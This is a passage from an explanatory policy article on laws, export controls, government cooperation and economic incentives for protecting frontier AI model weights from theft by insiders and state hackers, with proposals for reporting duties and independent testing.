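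The European Union imposes the most direct legal duty. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must ensure an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce this with fines of up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

A code of practice published in July 2025 explains how a company can comply. The company sets a security goal that names the attackers it intends to stop, which must include insiders as well as outsiders who lack state backing. It must then encrypt unreleased weights, restrict access to them, track every device that stores them and test its defences. If someone steals the weights, the company must report the theft to the EU's AI Office within five days of finding out.

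That goal resembles SL3. An earlier draft of the code specified SL3 or its equivalent, but the final version leaves more to the company's judgement. The code also exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anybody can download, which is reasonable because a thief would gain little by stealing it.

Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed all of it, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused. Meta still has to comply with the Act, but must find another way to show that its security is adequate.

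California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies its main duties to developers that have trained a model with a very large amount of computing power and earn more than $500 million a year. They must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights from theft and tampering. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation. The law sets no minimum level of security, so a company with a weak framework complies as long as it follows it.

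Under SB 53, developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but a theft of weights counts as one only if it results in death or injury. An intelligence service that copied a frontier model for its own research would normally cause neither. The company could therefore keep the theft from the state, much as OpenAI kept its 2023 forum break-in from the public.

Anthropic has proposed closing this gap. Under its June 2026 framework for regulating advanced AI, any unauthorised removal of a covered model's weights would be a critical safety incident, even if no one is hurt (Anthropic, 2026). The rules would target large developers, using thresholds that include spending more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

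New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes that brought it close to California's law. The act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations.

### Laws against thieves

American federal law mainly targets people who steal trade secrets. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 allows up to ten years in prison for stealing a trade secret, and up to 15 if the thief intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government. Prosecutors used both provisions against Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer, but only the theft convictions stood. Since 2016, companies have also been able to sue in federal court over stolen trade secrets.

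Britain has gone further in one respect with its National Security Act 2023, which makes it a crime to obtain or disclose a trade secret for a foreign power, punishable by up to 14 years in prison.

American trade-secret law gives companies an indirect reason to protect themselves, because it covers information only if the owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret. Courts don't expect perfection, and the measures they accept as reasonable fall far short of what is needed to stop an intelligence service. Prison terms also do little to deter hackers who work in Beijing or Moscow and don't plan to travel abroad.

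President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to tell the federal government about the physical and digital defences protecting their models' weights. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, on his first day back in office.

Now that Anthropic is publicly listed, it is also subject to an SEC rule, adopted in 2023, that gives companies four business days to disclose a serious cyber incident once they decide it would matter to investors. The theft of its model weights would surely matter to Anthropic's investors. But the four days begin only after the company has noticed the theft and judged its importance, and the rule lets the Attorney General delay disclosure for reasons of national security.

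### Export controls on model weights

In January 2025, the Biden administration put the weights of advanced AI models under export control for the first time. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion required a licence to send a model's weights abroad if the developer had trained the model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> calculations and had not published its weights. Companies from 18 allied countries got easier terms. The rule also set security conditions for storing such weights overseas.

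The rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Trump administration called the rule overly complex and burdensome. American companies had complained about it, as had allied governments that disliked their place in its ranking.

Thirteen months later, in June 2026, the government ordered a single company, Anthropic, to keep foreign nationals away from its latest models. The order reportedly came from the Commerce Department, which runs most export controls. American export law can treat showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, which may explain why the order concerned people's nationality and not only their location.

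Export controls are poorly suited to preventing theft because they rely on companies applying for licences, which thieves don't do. They can stop a company from selling weights to a prohibited customer or storing them in a poorly guarded foreign data centre, and they give prosecutors another charge to bring. The security conditions in the 2025 rule were probably its most useful part for preventing theft, but they applied only abroad, and the leading American companies keep many of their most valuable models in the United States.

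The June order did even less for security. It restricted who could use Anthropic's models but left the weights on the same servers behind the same controls. Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone, which cut off honest customers, including American ones. There was no public evidence that a foreign user had tried to steal anything.

### Help from governments

Rosen wants the government to give AI companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. This would help because an intelligence agency may know better than a company does how high a priority that company is for a hostile state. But the assessments would be hard to share, because the engineers who need to act on them may lack security clearances, and many are foreign citizens.

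Existing cooperation mostly concerns the misuse of models. CyberScoop reports that OpenAI and Anthropic gave the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK's AI Security Institute access to models, safety filters and training data. The two government bodies looked for ways to make the models misbehave. This testing is valuable but reveals little about whether someone could steal the weights.

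A White House executive order issued in June 2026 begins to make the government a source of shared cybersecurity guidance, according to *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, a strategy paper from the Washington research institute CSIS. The guidance is meant mainly for the many organisations that must fix their software before attackers use AI to find the flaws. AI developers would benefit too, since they run much of the same software.

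Companies also inform governments through their threat reports. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) describes attackers who used AI in cyberattacks, from state services to lone individuals in a growing number of countries. But a company sees only the attackers who use its own products, so it won't see a hacker who runs an open model on a private server.

Congress has also used the Pentagon's buying power. The defence authorisation act for 2026 required the Pentagon to develop physical and digital security requirements for the AI systems it buys. Contracts are an efficient way to set standards because a company that dislikes the terms can decline the work. But they don't bind a company that the Pentagon won't buy from, and in February the Pentagon moved to drop Anthropic.

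### Bills before Congress

None of the major federal proposals on frontier AI has become law. *The strongest AI bills yet*, a December 2026 article in the newsletter Transformer, compares three of them. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models, and leave stronger state laws in place.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The regulator could ask about security at that point, but the timing is poor because a thief may want a model most in the months before its release.

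The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, comes closest to dealing with theft. It would put government evaluators inside AI companies, where they could see what RAND's reviewers reportedly could not. It would also make developers liable for unintentional harm that their models do to others. Lawyers would probably argue over whether that includes deliberate harm by someone who stole the model. Most of the act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

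A narrower House bill from June 2025, the Advanced AI Security Readiness Act, would direct the NSA to write a guide to protecting AI technology from theft by hostile states. The guide would cost companies little and could include a classified annex with secrets that only the NSA knows, but companies would not have to follow the guidance.

### Why companies may do too little

Companies have good reasons to protect their models. *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts OpenAI's value at $852 billion after its March 2026 funding round, and much of that value depends on staying ahead of competitors. But Nevo expects companies to spend too little on security because much of the harm from a theft falls on others.

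Suppose a set of security measures costs $400 million a year and cuts the annual chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. If a theft would cost the company $4 billion, the measures save it an average of $200 million a year, which is less than it spends on them. If the theft would also cost everyone else $16 billion, through cyberattacks for example, the total saving averages $1 billion a year, well above the cost of the measures. These figures are invented, since nobody has measured either kind of loss, but the company's saving will fall well short of the total whenever outsiders bear much of the damage.

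The company may also lose less than it seems. A foreign intelligence service won't use the stolen file to start a rival chatbot business, so the company keeps its customers. If the company never notices the theft, it also avoids embarrassment.

Customers can't correct weak security at AI companies. A bank choosing between two AI models can compare their prices and try them out, but it can't see which company protects its model weights better. Insurers might require better security as a condition of cover, as they do with fire safety, but they have no record of past weight thefts to base premiums on.

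Delay is probably a bigger obstacle to better security than money. Even a security team that costs $125 million a year would take only about 0.015 per cent of OpenAI's March valuation. Rosen, too, warns that better security could slow the development of new models. A rule that applied to every American developer would at least stop the careful ones from falling behind the others.

Some evidence suggests that companies can act on more than short-term profit. Anthropic held Mythos Preview back from the public at obvious commercial cost, and it adopted ASL-3 before any law required it. Yet Anthropic also calls its own security inadequate against states while continuing to build more capable models, roughly as one would expect from a company that cares about the problem and can't afford to stop.

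### The case against mandates

There is no agreed security standard on which to base a legal requirement. RAND doesn't offer its security levels as a formal standard, its experts disagreed about the higher ones, and the SL5 draft is unfinished. A law that made the measures now listed compulsory could force companies to spend years on some that turn out not to matter.

Security also changes faster than legislation, and attackers look for weaknesses that the rules don't cover, which a compliance inspection can miss. Large companies are good at producing documents for inspectors, but this work can leave their security teams less time to look for intruders. Cathedral got into Anthropic through other companies' software, a risk that checklists tend to address with a signed form from the supplier.

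Detailed rules would burden small developers most, because they would pay for the same paperwork from much smaller revenues. High thresholds such as California's avoid much of this burden, but they also exempt a small company that trains an unusually dangerous model cheaply. Better training methods will make such models easier to produce at low cost.

Some opponents worry more about the government's role than about the paperwork. A regulator that held every company's security plans would be a valuable target for spies. The shutdown of Fable 5 shows that governments can use security powers bluntly.

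American rules don't bind Chinese developers either. If a foreign company publishes the weights of a model nearly as good as the best American ones, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3, heavy security around the American models protects a lead of months. That lead can be valuable when a model is unusually good at hacking, but for an ordinary chatbot it may not justify making staff work in a shielded room.

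These are good reasons not to order every frontier company to build to SL5. They are much weaker objections to requiring companies to report stolen weights confidentially or to let in an independent tester once a year. The reporting duty would place almost no burden on an honest company until its weights were stolen. Both requirements would also produce the evidence needed for a stricter rule. California could start by removing the wording that makes a theft reportable only after someone is killed or injured.

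Stricter requirements are easiest to justify for models that a company uses only internally. *Closing the AI Security Gap* recommends starting there, with protection strong enough to stop RAND's OC4 attackers. Such models often have fewer safeguards than public ones and more access to the company's own systems. They also don't serve customers, so the company can limit outgoing data without losing sales. Anthropic has at least one candidate, an unreleased model that its August report calls "Model 2". According to thezvi, it is somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 and intended only for internal use.
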